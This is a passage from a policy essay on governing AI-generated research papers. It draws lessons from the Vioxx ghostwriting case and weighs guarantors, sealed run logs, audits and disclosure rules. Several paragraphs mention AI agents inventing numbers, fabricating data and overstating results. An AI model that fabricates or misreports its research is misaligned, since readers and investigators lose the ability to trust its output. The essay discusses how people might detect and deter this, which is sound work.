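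Medical ghostwriting is closer, since the people who signed were real experts. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, 2008) examined about 250 company documents that emerged in lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. According to the documents, Merck employees prepared reports of clinical trials, sometimes with medical publishing companies, and then recruited academics to be authors, often listed first or second. One draft listed the first author as "External author?". For review articles, the recruited academic was commonly the only author and offered a fee. Of 72 published reviews, only 36 disclosed Merck's sponsorship or any payment to the author. Merck acknowledged using outside writers but disputed that the named authors had done little of the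 research or analysis.

Several reforms followed. Later in 2008 Merck settled with 29 states and the District of Columbia over its Vioxx advertising for $58 million and accepted restrictions on ghostwriting. Industry guidelines revised in 2009 recommended that companies name the writers they used and say who paid them. A 2010 US law required drug companies to report their payments to doctors. In 2013 ICMJE made agreeing to be accountable for the work a criterion for authorship, partly because some authors had denied responsibility when questions arose. Professional writers may still help with papers if authors disclose it. Few of the academics who had signed the ghostwritten papers seem to have faced any penalty.

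These reforms are only a partial model for AI-made papers. Merck had a drug to sell, so readers who learned of its role knew which way the paper might lean, whereas an AI system's mistakes can lean in any direction. The academics knew that someone else had written their papers, but a researcher may not know that a model invented a number. Unlike an AI system, a ghostwriter can also give evidence in court.

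The lesson about records does carry over. Lawyers, not journals, uncovered the Vioxx arrangements years later, because courts made Merck hand over its files. Few disputes about AI-made papers will lead to a lawsuit, so the records need to exist and be open to investigators before anyone asks for them.

### What new rules could add

The simplest proposal is a named human guarantor for every paper. This fits existing practice and worked well for the 3SUM paper, but two leading experts spent about a month on that one result. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released at once would take about 120 years of expert time. Most are presumably easier, and Lean could check many of the proofs, but guarantors would be tempted to sign without reading. Limiting how many papers one person can guarantee would help, for the same reason that arXiv limits submissions, but a mill could still hire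 more guarantors.

Authors could also be required to keep the prompts and logs of every run, so that investigators could find abandoned analyses and see where an invented number came from. Investigators can search for a number even when the logs are too long to read. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on that problem alone, which would take a person more than 700 years to read day and night. Objections more serious than length are that logs may contain patients' data or unpublished ideas, and that a dishonest author can edit or delete them. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the logs for one of their two papers because the original was still unpublished. A university or other outside body could store a sealed copy as the agent runs and open it only during an inquiry. Small teams without such support would find this a burden, so the rule should probably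 apply only when an agent ran the experiments or the analysis.

Requiring researchers to share their data and code would let others repeat the analysis, which agents make easy. If someone reran the code, this would catch a write-up that overstated its results. It wouldn't catch the faults that Kirgis and colleagues found, because their agents' research was poor even though its results could be reproduced. It also wouldn't reveal abandoned analyses.

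Random audits would make the other rules harder to ignore. Auditors would request the logs and data for each selected paper and rerun part of the work. If they checked 1% of papers, a paper mill that published 200 would have an 87% chance of at least one audit, compared with 2% for a scientist who published two. Audits would also measure how common serious faults are, which retraction counts can't do. But 1% of the papers published in 2025 is 63,000. At two working days each, auditing them would occupy about 570 people full-time, and nobody has offered to pay them. Auditors would also need the author's institution or funder to be willing to act on the findings, and some authors have neither. Publishers could start with papers whose authors disclose that an agent did most of the work, although this would give authors another reason to hide it.

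Developers could be required to publish how often their models invent data in research tasks, keep logs by default for users who want them, and answer questions from integrity investigators. A company whose tools scientists use could also have to explain what it does with their unpublished work. The Leiden Declaration asks that mathematicians' collaborations with industry meet the standards expected of colleagues. But journals can't enforce any of this against a company that doesn't publish with them, and someone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer knowing. Researchers may also not want a company to keep records of their ideas, especially one that might compete with them. Publishing fabrication rates seems easiest to defend, because it doesn't expose anyone's work.

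Separate venues like Agents4Science make it easier to be open about AI-made work. Its organisers suggest that journals adopt a checklist like theirs, covering each stage of the research. Sakana AI, in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, also favours transparency but asks whether reviewers should judge the science first, to avoid bias. One objection to a separate venue is that people who want credit for an agent's work will send it to an ordinary journal without disclosing the agent's role. Good results would also lose readers. If a rule had confined the 3SUM algorithm to a conference for AI-made papers, the specialists best able to check and extend it would have been less likely to read it.
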